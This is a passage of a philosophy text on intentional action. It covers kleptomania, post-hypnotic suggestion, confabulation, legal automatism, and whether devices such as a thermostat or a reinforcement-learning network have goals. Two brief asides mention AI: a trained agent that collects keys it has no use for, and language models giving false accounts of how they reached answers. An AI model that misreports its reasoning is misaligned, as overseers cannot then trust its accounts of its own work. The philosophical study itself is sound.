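### Irresistible, senseless or unresponsive

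If the person's decisions have some effect, philosophers need another account of what is wrong with her control. Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), located the problem in the gap between what she wants and what she values. Her thefts seem unfree because her desire to steal moves her regardless of what she thinks is worth doing, whether the desire has a cause or arises at random. Sehon, in *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, objects that this view makes every weak-willed act unfree, even watching mindless television when one ought to be washing the dishes.

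In *Skepticism about Weakness of Will* (1977), Watson compared weak-willed people with compulsive ones. Both act against their better judgement, and neither resists. Watson argued that a normal capacity for self-control would have been enough to resist the weak-willed person's desire, but not the compulsive person's. The difference therefore depends on how much self-control we can expect of people in general, and it does not make the compulsive person's act less intentional.

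In *Irresistible Desires* (1990), Alfred Mele rejected an earlier view that a desire is irresistible if the agent would act on it even when he believed he had sufficient reason not to. By that test, anyone who eats a dessert against her better judgement has an irresistible desire for it. Mele's own account depends on what the agent is able to do at the time, which can include more than using willpower. Clare could look away from the display, picture the store detective or telephone a friend. If she could have done any of these and it would have worked, her desire was not irresistible. Mele also assumed that people act intentionally on irresistible desires, even when we should not blame them.

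Joel Feinberg doubted that strictly irresistible desires exist, because it always seems true that the person would have resisted if she had tried harder. In *What Is So Special about Mental Illness?* (1970), he focused instead on the motive. An ordinary thief's greed makes sense to him and to us, but a kleptomaniac's motive serves none of her other interests and is senseless even to her. This describes Clare well as she stands on the pavement with a pair of socks she could have bought. But a senseless motive isn't necessarily hard to control, so we need to consider control as well as motive.

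In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza divide reasons-responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them. Clare's receptivity seems nearly intact. She knows that stealing is wrong, that she may get caught and that she doesn't need socks. Her reactivity is patchy, because a police officer beside her would stop her but those reasons did not. Past punishment doesn't reliably stop people either, since 23 of the 25 people in the 2009 trial had been arrested at least once and were still stealing.

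For moral responsibility, Fischer and Ravizza require a regular, intelligible pattern of receptivity but only weak reactivity, meaning that the process that produced the action would have produced a different one in response to at least one sufficient reason. They argue that a process able to react to one such reason can react to any. On this view, a person with kleptomania who would not steal in front of a police officer is reactive enough to be responsible, provided that the same process operates when the officer is there and that it is the person's own.

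Mele replied with the example of a man with agoraphobia who cannot bring himself to leave his house for his daughter's wedding, but who would run outside if the house were on fire. It seems harsh to conclude from this that he could also have left for the wedding. If that conclusion is unjustified, Clare's caution around police officers is poor evidence that she could have acted on the thought that stealing is wrong. It makes more sense to ask how wide a range of reasons would have changed what she did, which is a matter of degree.

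Sehon argues that freedom comes in degrees. He holds that we explain an action by its goal, and that we look for the explanation that makes the agent as rational as the facts permit. We assess whether the behaviour suits the goal and whether the goal has value from the agent's point of view. We also consider what she would have done in slightly different circumstances. An action is freer the better it does on this assessment.

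His cases are addiction and weakness of will, but the same reasoning applies to kleptomania. Satisfying an urge is an intelligible goal, so we can understand why an addict takes a drug, and he would not take it without the urge. Someone struck by lightning, by contrast, would collapse whatever she wanted. But the addict would take the drug despite almost any reason not to, so he is only minimally free. Clare's freedom falls somewhere between the addict's and an ordinary thief's. Sehon asked 18 students how free a smoker is if she lights up against her own judgement and feels that she can't help it, and 13 chose an answer between completely free and completely unfree.

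He then infers that behaviour is also done on purpose to a greater or lesser degree, which does not follow. In one of his examples, a man called Scott spends the evening eating crisps in front of the television when he thinks he should be finishing a paper. Writing would have been more rational, and perhaps his taste for crisps makes Scott a little less free, but he isn't eating them any less on purpose.

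### Taking the socks without wanting them

Clare's theft has most of the marks of intentional action. She guides her hand to the socks and into the bag. She would move the strap if it were in the way, and would probably wait if an assistant turned round, whereas Davidson's climber would have let go of the rope in any case. She knows what she is doing under the relevant description, since she knows that she has not paid. Rigato's ladder put kleptomania below the level of action, on the ground that it involves a drive without an intention. But some patients leave work early to go shoplifting, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of an intention.

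It is less clear whether Clare has a reason for stealing, but the obvious candidate is relief. All ten of Grant and Kim's patients said that stealing ended the urge, though shame and guilt followed, and someone who has felt that relief hundreds of times presumably expects it. If Clare wants the tension to stop, believes that taking the socks will stop it, and takes them because of that desire and belief, she meets Davidson's requirements for acting for a reason.

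But relief could be an effect of the theft without being her reason for it. A woman who has been longing to tell her brother the truth may feel better after telling him, even if she did it for his sake. To find out whether Clare steals for relief, we would need to know whether she would still take the socks if she believed that a walk round the block would end the tension just as well. We can't tell from the naltrexone trial whether patients had been stealing for the high they got from it, because although Grant thinks the drug works partly by blocking that high, it also weakened the urge to steal.

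If relief is not her reason, Clare may simply want to steal, as a furious person wants to slam a window. She then has no further purpose, but she still steals intentionally.

Neither account supplies a reason for wanting the socks. Anscombe remarked that if someone says he wants a saucer of mud, we need to hear what is desirable about it before we can understand him. Clare can perhaps tell us what is desirable about *taking* the socks, but she has nothing to say for having them. Of the 40 patients whom Aboujaoude and colleagues interviewed, 27 said that particular objects triggered their stealing. A trigger may explain why she took socks and not a scarf, but it is not a consideration in favour of owning socks. (A trained agent that collects keys it has no use for raises a similar puzzle.)

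She may also fail to state the reason she has. "I don't know what came over me" would be a sincere answer, and Anscombe held that someone who says "I don't know why I did it" still accepts the question "Why?". Clare may lack a use for the object, an understanding of her own motive and much of the ability to act on reasons against stealing, but none of these gaps makes the taking itself half-intentional.

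### Intentional theft and blame

Lawyers and juries have often treated the two questions as one. *Kleptomania*, an article from 1885, describes the trial of an English physician's wife who had hidden several small items from a draper's shop in her dress. Her defence was that things so trivial could not be the object of "intentional theft", and that she was not responsible because an uncontrollable impulse had compelled her. The first claim denies that she stole intentionally, and her hiding the items counts against it. The second could be true even if she took them all on purpose. The jurors had reached no verdict after some hours, probably, the article suggests, because they felt sorry for her husband, and the court discharged them.

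Whether someone acts intentionally is a separate question from how much we should blame them. In Ayer's example of constraint, a man points a pistol at your head and demands your money. You can still refuse, and if you hand it over you do so intentionally, for an excellent reason, but nobody would blame you. We also blame people for things they do unintentionally, as when a driver who never checked her mirror knocks down a cyclist. Clare stole the socks intentionally, but how much we should blame her depends on how hard it was for her to resist, what she could have done beforehand to avoid the temptation, and whether she had any chance of treatment.

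## Whose goal is carried out after a post-hypnotic suggestion?

Clare couldn't explain why she took the socks, but people who act on a post-hypnotic suggestion sometimes do something just as pointless and give a fluent but false explanation. The hypnotist tells a hypnotised person that after waking she will do a certain thing, usually in response to a cue such as a word or a handclap. He often adds that she will forget being told. He then wakes her and gives the cue, and if she does what he suggested, he may ask her why.

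In the late nineteenth century, doctors such as Hippolyte Bernheim in France and Albert Moll in Germany liked to demonstrate post-hypnotic suggestion. In *Hypnotism*, Moll describes telling a hypnotised man that, once awake, he would fetch a flower-pot from the window-sill, wrap a cloth round it, set it down on the sofa and give it three bows. The man woke and did all of it. He explained that the plant might have died of cold, so he had wrapped it up and put it on the sofa, which was near the fire. He said he had bowed because he was pleased with himself for having such a bright idea.

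Moll warned against treating such inventions as the rule. Some of his subjects said they had felt impelled to act, and others said only that the idea had come into their heads. The hypnotist could even determine the answer in advance by suggesting that the subject would believe he had acted freely. Moll told another subject, a fellow doctor, that he would give his own name as Moll whenever Moll laid a hand on his forehead. The doctor did so every time, although he remembered the suggestion perfectly well, knew his real name, and knew that the effect was purely mental.

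The man with the flower-pot knew what he was doing and thought it was his own idea, but was apparently wrong about why he did it. The doctor knew what he was doing and why, but felt unable to do anything else. We can't learn much about control from either demonstration, because Moll was in the room and the men may have been obliging him. Someone who wraps up a flower-pot to oblige Moll does it intentionally and for a good reason, even if he gives a different one.

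### Away from the hypnotist

In 1954 the psychologist Seymour Fisher told 13 hypnotised people that they would scratch their right ear whenever they heard the word "psychology", and they did. When a colleague came in and the conversation turned informal, nine of them stopped responding to the word. Seven of the nine started again when Fisher hinted that the experiment was still going on. He concluded that people carry out a post-hypnotic suggestion only when they think the hypnotist expects it.

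Orne, Sheehan and Evans (1968), in *Occurrence of posthypnotic behavior outside the experimental setting*, suspected that Fisher's subjects had sensibly assumed he didn't want them to scratch their ears at the word "psychology" for the rest of their lives. So they set a time limit, telling 17 highly hypnotisable students that for the next 48 hours their right hand would touch their forehead whenever they heard the word "experiment". They asked the students to return the next day. The real test took place in the waiting room, where a receptionist slipped the word into remarks about payment and appointments as the students left, and again when they came back.

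The researchers told another 14 students, whom they had been almost unable to hypnotise, to fake hypnosis. The hypnotist didn't know who was faking, except that he recognised one hypnotised student's name. These simulators showed how someone who only wanted to satisfy him would behave. They were also alert to tricks, so if the receptionist's remarks had looked like a test, they should have responded to them.

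Five of the 17 hypnotised students responded to the receptionist on both days, and none of the simulators did (p = 0.043). Three simulators responded on the first day only, two of them because they thought someone might be watching. No simulator responded to her on the second day. A few moments later, the hypnotist used the word in conversation in the corridor, and all but one of the simulators responded, compared with only 59 per cent of the hypnotised students.

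The simulators were trying to fool the hypnotist, so touching their foreheads was useful only when he could see it. The five students who also did it in front of the receptionist must have had a different goal. The experiment distinguished these two goals, which had produced the same gesture, by changing who was watching.

Five people is not many, however, and the receptionist was the only observer and knew which group some of the students belonged to. Orne and colleagues reply that she did not know how each student had performed with the hypnotist, and that this predicted who responded to her. Of the six hypnotised students who had passed every one of his tests, five responded to her at least once. (The paper's results section puts the number who did so on both days at three, and its discussion at five.)

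*Behavioral persistence in carrying out a posthypnotic suggestion beyond the hypnotic context* (Damaser, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2010) describes a later attempt to repeat the finding, in which Nicholas Spanos and his team had other students give the cue in places with no connection to the research. Almost nobody responded, though many subjects still responded to the hypnotist up to a week later. Together, the two studies suggest that most post-hypnotic behaviour depends on the setting and that a few very responsive people may be exceptions.

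Even these exceptions were not responding by reflex. *Some comments on the nature of posthypnotic behavior* (Sheehan and Orne, 1968) reports that all five stopped touching their foreheads when the hypnotist used the word just before lifting the suggestion, because they understood that he was about to do so. Another student noticed that he kept smoothing his hair when he heard "experiment", began to listen for the word and tried to keep his hand down, "which was a challenge". Students who became suspicious often managed to stop themselves, much as Ruth can stop her tongue once she notices it moving.

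### A postcard every day

To see whether a suggestion could sustain a longer task than touching one's forehead, Esther Damaser gave students 150 addressed postcards in the 1960s and told them to post one every day. Some received the instruction under hypnosis, some as an ordinary request after they woke, and some in both forms. Among the 29 participants Damaser and colleagues analysed, those who had only the suggestion sent an average of 20.5 cards, while the others averaged 44. The difference between suggestion and request was clear among moderately hypnotisable students but too small to be reliable among highly hypnotisable ones.

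Barnier and McConkey (1998), in *Posthypnotic Responding Away from the Hypnotic Setting*, adapted the task and again found that people sent more cards after a request than after a suggestion. In their second experiment, hypnotised people sent more cards than simulators did, but no more than people the experimenters had simply asked. Hypnosis is evidently not an especially powerful way to get someone to do something.

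The suggestion did change how people understood the task. In Barnier and McConkey's interviews, people given a request said they sent the cards because they had agreed to, while those given a suggestion described a compulsion that took little effort to obey. In Damaser's interviews, too, people with only the suggestion thought they were supposed to post cards for as long as they felt compelled to, while people with a request thought they should go on for as long as they possibly could. One woman with only the suggestion was sure that the hypnotist had said one week, and couldn't work out why he had given her so many cards.

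A promise gives you a reason to post today's card whether or not you feel like it. The people acting on a suggestion seem to have had no such reason, or at least none they could remember, so they stopped when the urge faded. But a person who takes a card from the pile, carries it to a postbox and remembers to do the same tomorrow is guiding her behaviour towards an outcome, even if she can't say why she is doing it.

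### Forgetting the suggestion

The hypnotist's instruction to forget makes the demonstrations more dramatic, because the subject no longer knows the true answer to "Why?", but it matters less to the behaviour. According to Sheehan and Orne, the psychiatrist Griffith Edwards gave people a suggestion that affected their reaction times in *Post-hypnotic Amnesia and Post-hypnotic Effect* (1965). When he restored their memory of the suggestion and tested them again, the effect was unchanged.

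In Sheehan and Orne's data, three students who remembered the suggestion still responded to the hypnotist, and four who had completely forgotten it did not always respond. But everyone who responded consistently, both to him and away from him, had forgotten it. Sheehan and Orne's explanation is that the hypnotist had told these students to forget, so those who remembered had already failed at part of the task. Such a student might think it cheating to touch her forehead unless she really felt compelled to.

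You can act intentionally without knowing where your intention came from. Ruth may have forgotten that her grandmother taught her to open a window when the toast burns, but she still opens it on purpose. The more serious question is whether the person knows, at the time, that she intends what she is doing.

### A key press that feels like an accident

People who respond to suggestions commonly say that the movement felt involuntary, but they may say so only to be polite. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Lush, Caspar and colleagues (2017) looked for a sign of this feeling that did not depend on asking people about it. When people press a key and hear a tone a quarter of a second later, they tend to judge that the tone came earlier than it did. The shift is smaller if someone else moves their finger.

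The participants watched a dot travel round a clock face and reported where it was when they heard the tone. In one condition, they pressed the key when they wished. In another, the experimenter pulled their finger down with a loop of fabric. For the third, she had told them under hypnosis that their finger would move by itself after a clap. She clapped her hands, and they were then free to choose the moment, as in the first condition.

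| | Shift of the tone, highly hypnotisable | Shift of the tone, moderately hypnotisable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key press | 131 ms | 120 ms |
| Key press after the suggestion | 69 ms | 118 ms |
| Finger pulled by the experimenter | 51 ms | 84 ms |

The suggestion roughly halved the shift in the highly hypnotisable group. It made no detectable difference to the moderately hypnotisable group, who also said that their key presses felt voluntary. The highly hypnotisable group had only ten people, after Lush and colleagues left out seven others who had reported at some point that the pressing felt fully voluntary. This was reasonable because they wanted to study the feeling of involuntariness, but it means that the result describes people on whom the suggestion worked, not hypnotisable people in general.

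The result makes it less likely that these ten people were merely being polite, but it does not show that they pressed the key without intending to, because a missing intention and an unnoticed one could both reduce the shift. Lush and colleagues argue that hypnotic actions are too flexible and appropriate for the intention to be missing, and that the person's awareness of the intention changes instead. Their conclusion depends mostly on the flexibility of the actions, and that argument seems sound. The participants had to wait until the dot had gone round at least once and press before it had gone round six times, and they did this in trial after trial. There would be no reason for this timing if their fingers had really moved by themselves.

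### Dissociation, role-taking and cold control

Psychologists have explained these findings in several ways, which differ over what the subject intends and how much she knows about it.

Dissociation theories hold that hypnosis separates processes that normally work together. In the stronger version, which Erik Woody and Kenneth Bowers proposed in 1994, the suggestion triggers the behaviour more or less directly, with little help from the system that normally plans and supervises action. If they are right, a forehead touch is not intentional and belongs with the alienated behaviour on Rigato's ladder. In a weaker version, the supervising system works normally, but the person loses track of what it is doing.

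Spanos, like Theodore Sarbin before him, thought that hypnotised people are playing a role. They do what they believe a good hypnotic subject would do, and part of the role is to experience their movements as involuntary. They needn't be pretending, since an enthusiastic subject can be as absorbed in her part as an actor who really cries. On this theory she acts intentionally and for an ordinary reason, to be a good subject, though she may sincerely deny it.

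A person who intends to lift her arm normally also has the thought that she intends to. In their cold control theory, Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner propose that a hypnotised person forms the intention without that thought, so the movement surprises her. On this account, she acts intentionally by Davidson's and Frankfurt's standards, since the intention causes and guides what she does, but she lacks what Anscombe called practical knowledge.

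Role-taking explains well why Fisher's subjects stopped when the experiment seemed to be over, and why Spanos's confederates failed to get a response. It does less well with the five students at the receptionist's desk and with one result from Spanos's own study. After the experimenters asked everyone to be honest, the hypnotised people and the simulators still gave significantly different ratings of how involuntary their responses had been, so if the hypnotised people were also playing a part, they seem not to have known it.

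The stronger dissociation theory, by contrast, makes the behaviour too automatic. Polito and Arbige (2024), in *Hypnotic involuntariness and the classic suggestion effect*, cite an argument that hypnotic responses aren't inevitable reactions to a stimulus and, unlike automatic processes, seem to use up mental resources. They also cite contrary evidence from an experiment in which certain suggestions led people to hold back correct answers to quiz questions, in a task that people normally do almost automatically. Perhaps no single theory covers every subject. But an intention the person is unaware of seems to explain the key presses best, because it accounts for both the careful timing and the feeling that the finger moved by itself.

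The theories disagree about whose goal the subject carries out. On the role-taking view, the goal is her own, and the suggestion only specifies how to pursue it. On the cold control view, the goal started with the hypnotist, but she now has it too. People often take on goals this way. If Ruth asks her husband to shut the window and he does, shutting it has become his goal as well as hers, but he knows he has taken it on and could have refused. On the stronger dissociation view, the subject never takes on the goal and is more like a device that the hypnotist has set to respond to a certain word.

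### What does a false reason show?

The man with the flower-pot said that he wanted to save the plant. People who have not been hypnotized also give doubtful explanations of what they do. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best. The passers-by preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the experimenters asked whether it could have mattered, almost all said no. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little access to the processes behind their choices and instead cite whatever cause seems plausible.

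Peters (2014), in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*, describes two odder cases. In one, Petter Johansson and his colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the rejected photograph as though it were the chosen one, and asked why the person had picked it. Most people didn't notice the switch, and explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

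In the other case, surgeons had disconnected the brain hemispheres of a patient known as Joe. Michael Gazzaniga flashed the word "walk" to Joe's right hemisphere. Joe got up and left the van where the experiment was taking place. When Gazzaniga asked why, Joe said he was going to the house to get a Coke. The left hemisphere controls speech in most people, and Joe's left hemisphere had not received the instruction.

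The philosopher Peter Carruthers takes such cases to show that we learn about our own intentions by interpreting ourselves, much as we interpret other people. Peters is sympathetic but points out that some patients don't interpret themselves when one would expect them to. People with anarchic hand syndrome, in which one hand reaches for things against its owner's will, do not invent an intention to explain the hand's movements. One patient begged her hand to stop embarrassing her at dinner. Similarly, some of Moll's subjects supplied a reason, while others reported only an impulse.

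Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, thinks that psychologists have drawn the wrong lesson from the stockings experiment. He distinguishes the consideration on which a person acts from the facts that explain why it appealed to her. A shopper who picks the right-hand pair because it seems better knit is wrong about the knit, but she is not mistaken about her reason. The position of the stockings may explain why she thought they were better knit, but it was not the reason on which she acted. Similarly, an employer may believe, only because of prejudice, that a man types faster than a woman who also applied, and hire him on that basis. Prejudice explains the decision, but the employer's reason was the man's supposed speed.

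This is a good reply to the stockings experiment. It doesn't prove that the shoppers reported their reasons correctly, because some of them may have picked a pair first and thought of the knit afterwards. But Nisbett and Wilson's experiment can't distinguish those shoppers from ones who chose a pair for its knit, so it can't show that people are generally wrong about their reasons.

The reply doesn't work for the photographs, since nobody can have chosen one face because of features that belong to the other. Sandis accepts that people confabulate in that case, and suggests that they may have had no reason for the original choice. He treats hypnosis similarly. In his view, the hypnotised person acts because of the hypnotist's instruction but "does not act upon considerations", so she has no real reason that she could misidentify.

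That seems too quick. By Sandis's own distinction, the suggestion could have made Moll's subject see the cold as a reason to wrap up the plant, just as the position of the stockings made the knit look finer. He would then have acted on the reason he gave. Moll didn't test this, but he could have done so by remarking, before the man reached the window-sill, that this kind of plant thrives in the cold. The man's explanation would have been true if he had then left the pot where it was, and a confabulation if he had wrapped it up anyway and produced another reason. The bow makes confabulation more likely, because people who are pleased with themselves seldom bow three times to a flower-pot.

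Even a clear confabulation is little evidence about whether the person had a goal. Joe's story about the Coke was false, but he got up, found the door and walked out in response to the word. His right hemisphere may well have understood the instruction and acted on it, while his left hemisphere, which spoke, had to guess why. (Language models also give false accounts of how they reached their answers.) A false reason does show that we can't rely on the person's account to find out what the goal was. We have to change the circumstances and see what the person does, as Orne and colleagues did in the waiting room.

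### Hypnosis and the law

If a hypnotist suggested to Ruth that she take the neighbour's umbrella, and she took it, would she be to blame? In *Doing without deliberation*, Levy and Bayne (2004) consider why the law excuses automatism, meaning complex behaviour by someone who is not fully conscious of what he is doing. In 1987 Ken Parks, a Canadian, drove 23 kilometres in his sleep, attacked his wife's parents and killed her mother. A court acquitted him. Yet we hold people responsible for many things they do without thinking, such as pocketing a banknote that a stranger has dropped.

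Levy and Bayne distinguish automatisms from ordinary habitual actions by what happens when something goes wrong. A driver on a familiar road hardly attends to what she is doing, but if a lorry pulls out, she takes conscious control at once. A sleepwalker who meets an obstacle stays confused and does not regain control. They suggest that automatism excuses a person partly for this reason, and partly because she does things she would not normally do and cannot supervise them. They count trance states as automatisms.

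But Ruth would be awake when she took the umbrella. The students who noticed their hands rising to their foreheads could often stop, which makes them more like the driver than the sleepwalker. If Ruth would have put the umbrella back as soon as the neighbour called out, she had much of the control that Parks lacked. But she could hardly have used it before she noticed something wrong, and someone who thinks an impulse is her own idea may not notice.

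The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for US state legislation, requires a voluntary act for any crime. Its list of acts that do not qualify includes reflexes, movements during sleep, and conduct "during hypnosis or resulting from hypnotic suggestion", and ends with any other movement that is not a product of the person's effort or determination. This wording implies that post-hypnotic acts are not a product of the person's effort or determination either, which matches the stronger dissociation theory and contradicts both the role-taking and cold control theories.

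The rule may be defensible even if the psychology behind it is wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The actus reus of Dr. Caligari*, argues that the law often needs a definite answer where the philosophy of action has none. If a poisoner's victim dies long after swallowing the poison, philosophers can explain why it is hard to say when the killing took place, but a court may have to settle on a date for its own reasons. Similarly, a legislature can decide not to punish people for acting on a suggestion because they had no fair chance to consider it, whether or not they acted intentionally. The Code still holds a person accountable for a crime if he has the guilty state of mind that the crime requires and causes an innocent person to carry it out, so a hypnotist who wanted the umbrella stolen would be accountable for the theft.

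## Is controlled behaviour enough for having a goal?

People who act on a post-hypnotic suggestion can offer a reason, even if it is false. Many devices control an outcome but cannot give any reason for what they do, and philosophers disagree about which of them, if any, have goals.

Suppose Ruth gets tired of opening the kitchen window and buys a motor for it. Four different controllers could run the motor:

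- a thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as the kitchen warms up and closes a switch;
- a lookup table, in which an engineer has written a command next to every possible combination of readings from the smoke, heat and rain sensors;
- a trained network, which received a numerical reward for clear air during training and now turns each set of readings straight into a command;
- a planner, which has learned how the kitchen responds to each command, and which works out the results of several sequences of commands before choosing one.

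If a gust blows the window shut, all four will open it again. From the outside, this looks like what Frankfurt calls guidance. But it is hard to say whether a box on Ruth's wall adjusts the window as a whole agent or only as a local mechanism, so it helps to consider what other philosophers have required.

### Goals that help us predict

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett set the least demanding condition for having a goal. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, describes the three ways of predicting behaviour that Dennett distinguished. We can use the laws of physics, or assume that the thing will work as its designer intended. We can also take what Dennett called the intentional stance, working out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its senses and needs, and predicting that it will act rationally. For example, a thirsty animal that can see a pool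 will walk towards it, unless it also sees a lion there. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires, whatever is going on inside it.

Dennett added two restrictions. The intentional stance has to give us predictions that we could not feasibly get otherwise, and we should not attribute more detailed beliefs than those predictions need. He allowed that it can be useful to treat a thermostat as wanting to maintain some state. But a thermostat can't tell a kitchen from a greenhouse, so at most it believes that something is too something. Anyone who knows about the metal strip can predict what the window will do just as well without mentioning wants, so Ruth's thermostat barely qualifies, if at all. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* adopts Dennett's test for the most basic kind of goal and excludes pocket calculators because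 they don't keep seeking or maintaining any state. A chess computer passes easily, since its opponent can hardly predict its moves without asking what it is trying to capture. Ruth's network and planner pass if she can't follow their calculations but can rely on them to get rid of smoke.

The lookup table is a harder case because, if it gives the same commands as the planner, it is just as predictable and so seems to have the same goal. Ned Block made this kind of objection in 1981 with an imaginary machine, later called Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a database of all possible exchanges. Most people don't think such a machine would be intelligent, however well it talked.

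One reply is that nobody could build a table large enough to produce very varied behaviour. Three sensors with ten settings each require only a thousand lines, but if the right command depended on the last forty sets of readings, the table would need 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, lines. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so any real system with such varied behaviour must work in some other way. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models are not Blockheads, because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only so much. This reply is a good reason to trust behaviour as evidence, but it doesn't help with small tables. The engineer who wrote a thousand lines for Ruth's window can predict what it will do by reading them, while Ruth has to think about smoke. Dennett would say that the pattern she relies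 on is real even if the engineer doesn't need it. Other researchers have since based formal measures of goal-directedness on his idea.

### Goals that come from learning

Fred Dretske thought that behaviour counts as action only if what an internal state indicates helps to explain why that state causes the behaviour. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions. An internal state must correlate with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce a certain output when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird that pecks at various things may learn to eat red pellets because they taste good. Its visual state then causes it to peck, and does so because that state has correlated with red pellets.

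The thermostat fails Dretske's test because the manufacturer connected the strip to the switch. The table also fails, while the network and the planner pass. Dennett objected that it should not matter whether learning, evolution or a designer made the connection. The obvious reply is that thermostats would then be agents, as would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying by itself. He suggests that agents also need some independence from what their designers knew, and then accepts Dretske's point.

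His own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by supervised learning, in which the system receives the correct answer after each attempt. A pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the output "panda" because of this correlation. So AlexNet meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

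Butlin argues that what it lacks is sensitivity to the later effects of its outputs. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct answer. The system gets a reward after each output, and its output also affects the situation it faces next. One method, called Q-learning, was behind a system that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

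R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ discounts later rewards.

Suppose that Ruth's network learned this way, and that her window has a latch. Releasing the latch earns no reward, but pushing the unlatched window clears the air and earns a reward of 10. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment removes half the error. The first successful push raises the estimate for pushing to 5. The next time the network releases the latch, it again earns no reward, but the error is now 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for releasing the latch rises to 2.25. The network comes to release the latch because doing so makes the rewarded push possible. A supervised network could learn the same two movements from labelled examples, but its training would not reflect that one prepares for the other.

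On Butlin's account, a system has a goal only if it came to produce its outputs through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to this kind of instrumental value. The network qualifies, even if the engineer has switched off further learning. The planner qualifies because it learned its model of the kitchen. It would not qualify if its programmer had supplied the model, so many chess programs have goals on Dennett's account but not on Butlin's. A system can store its information in tables and still have goals. R-Max, an algorithm Butlin gives as an example of an agent, keeps its whole model in lookup tables, but it fills them in by exploring and uses them to look several steps ahead.

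The most serious difficulty is that this account makes goals depend on history. An engineer could record everything the network does and train a second network, by supervised learning, to copy it. The two would behave identically, yet Butlin holds that only the original has a goal. He also accepts that a perfect replica of a human being that formed by chance in a swamp would not at first be an agent. He replies that identical behaviour can have different explanations. The original network releases the latch because doing so led to clear air in the past, while the copy does so because it was trained on examples of the latch being released.

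That difference is real, but it is less clear that it determines which of them has a goal. If the engineer moved the original's weights to a new chip, the chip would have no training history of its own, yet it would be odd to say that the goal was lost in the move. Butlin could answer that moving the weights preserves the structure that learning produced, while imitating the behaviour does not. Training history is good evidence of what a system's behaviour is for, but the case for making it part of what a goal *is* seems weaker.

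Butlin also says his account does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed rather than habitual. By his standard, the network could have the goal of clear air even if all its behaviour is habitual.

### Does looking ahead provide reasons?

Suppose the neighbour lights a bonfire, so that opening the window lets smoke in. The planner will keep the window shut once its model includes this. The network may go on opening the window until further training lowers the estimated value of doing so.

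*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) claims that systems able to search ahead like this can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. As Dung summarises the argument, such a system represents facts that count in favour of an action, given its goals, and acts on those facts. The planner leaves the window shut because it represents that opening it will bring in smoke.

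Dung replies that this shows only goal-directed control, which means that the system chooses actions by calculating the value of their likely outcomes. If that were enough for acting for reasons, the calculations a person's brain makes to steer her arm to a cup might count too, even though she can't reflect on or experience them. Dung thinks a reason has to be a reason *for the system*. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can consider its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them, but he leaves open whether a simpler system could act for reasons without this ability.

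A defender of Butlin can answer that the calculations for moving an arm belong to a part of the person, whereas the planner's search determines what the whole device does. This is Frankfurt's distinction again, and it has some force. But the planner's considerations bear only on how to reach its goal, not on whether to pursue it. It can't evaluate whether clear air is worth having, or whether the bonfire is a good reason to put up with a stuffy kitchen.

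### Purposes without reasons

Butterfill's *Two kinds of purposive action* draws a distinction that fits the planner better. It separates actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. Suppose you see the last bus about to leave and start running, aware only of dismay at the thought of missing it. You might be running to reach the bus in time, or so that the driver will see you and wait. One of these may be why you run, in that you would not have run otherwise, even though you are not aware of it.

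Philosophers have usually treated explaining purposive action as one problem with two rival solutions. For example, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up, and his reason could be that she likes lilies or that she likes being given flowers of any kind. Those whom Butterfill calls Mentalists, including Davidson, say that which reason he has depends on his state of mind. Teleologists, such as Ruth Millikan, say that it depends on the function of what he does. If buying lilies has cheered people up in the past because they liked lilies, then his reason is that Sarah likes lilies, whatever he thinks. Butterfill argues that the Teleologists are right about unreflective actions and the Mentalists about actions done for reasons.

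Butterfill argues that behaviour is purposive if having a goal can lead the agent to any of a range of actions, and normally leads to whichever is most appropriate. This doesn't require the agent to think about reasons, and he takes experiments with rats to show that they can behave this way. He is answering the Mentalist, who holds that behaviour without any awareness of reasons is only a complicated response. He also opposes the Teleologist's view that awareness of reasons merely monitors what we do. His example is Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Tom acts for a purpose and is irrational by his own standards, and a Teleologist has trouble explaining how he can do both. The example is a little hard to believe, since someone who really knew this would more likely be overtaking for the thrill.

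The thermostat fails Butterfill's standard for purposive behaviour because it has only one way to respond to heat. The table and the network have many responses, but neither seems to contain a goal that anyone could change separately. If Ruth decided she cared more about warmth than clear air, someone would have to rewrite the table or retrain the network. With the planner, they would only have to change which outcomes it values, because it would then use its model of the kitchen to choose different commands. A Teleologist might be more willing to attribute a goal to the network, because training preserved its responses for their effects. But none of the four systems is aware of a reason as a reason, so on Butterfill's view the planner's behaviour is at most purposive and unreflective, like running for the bus.

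### Davidson's missile

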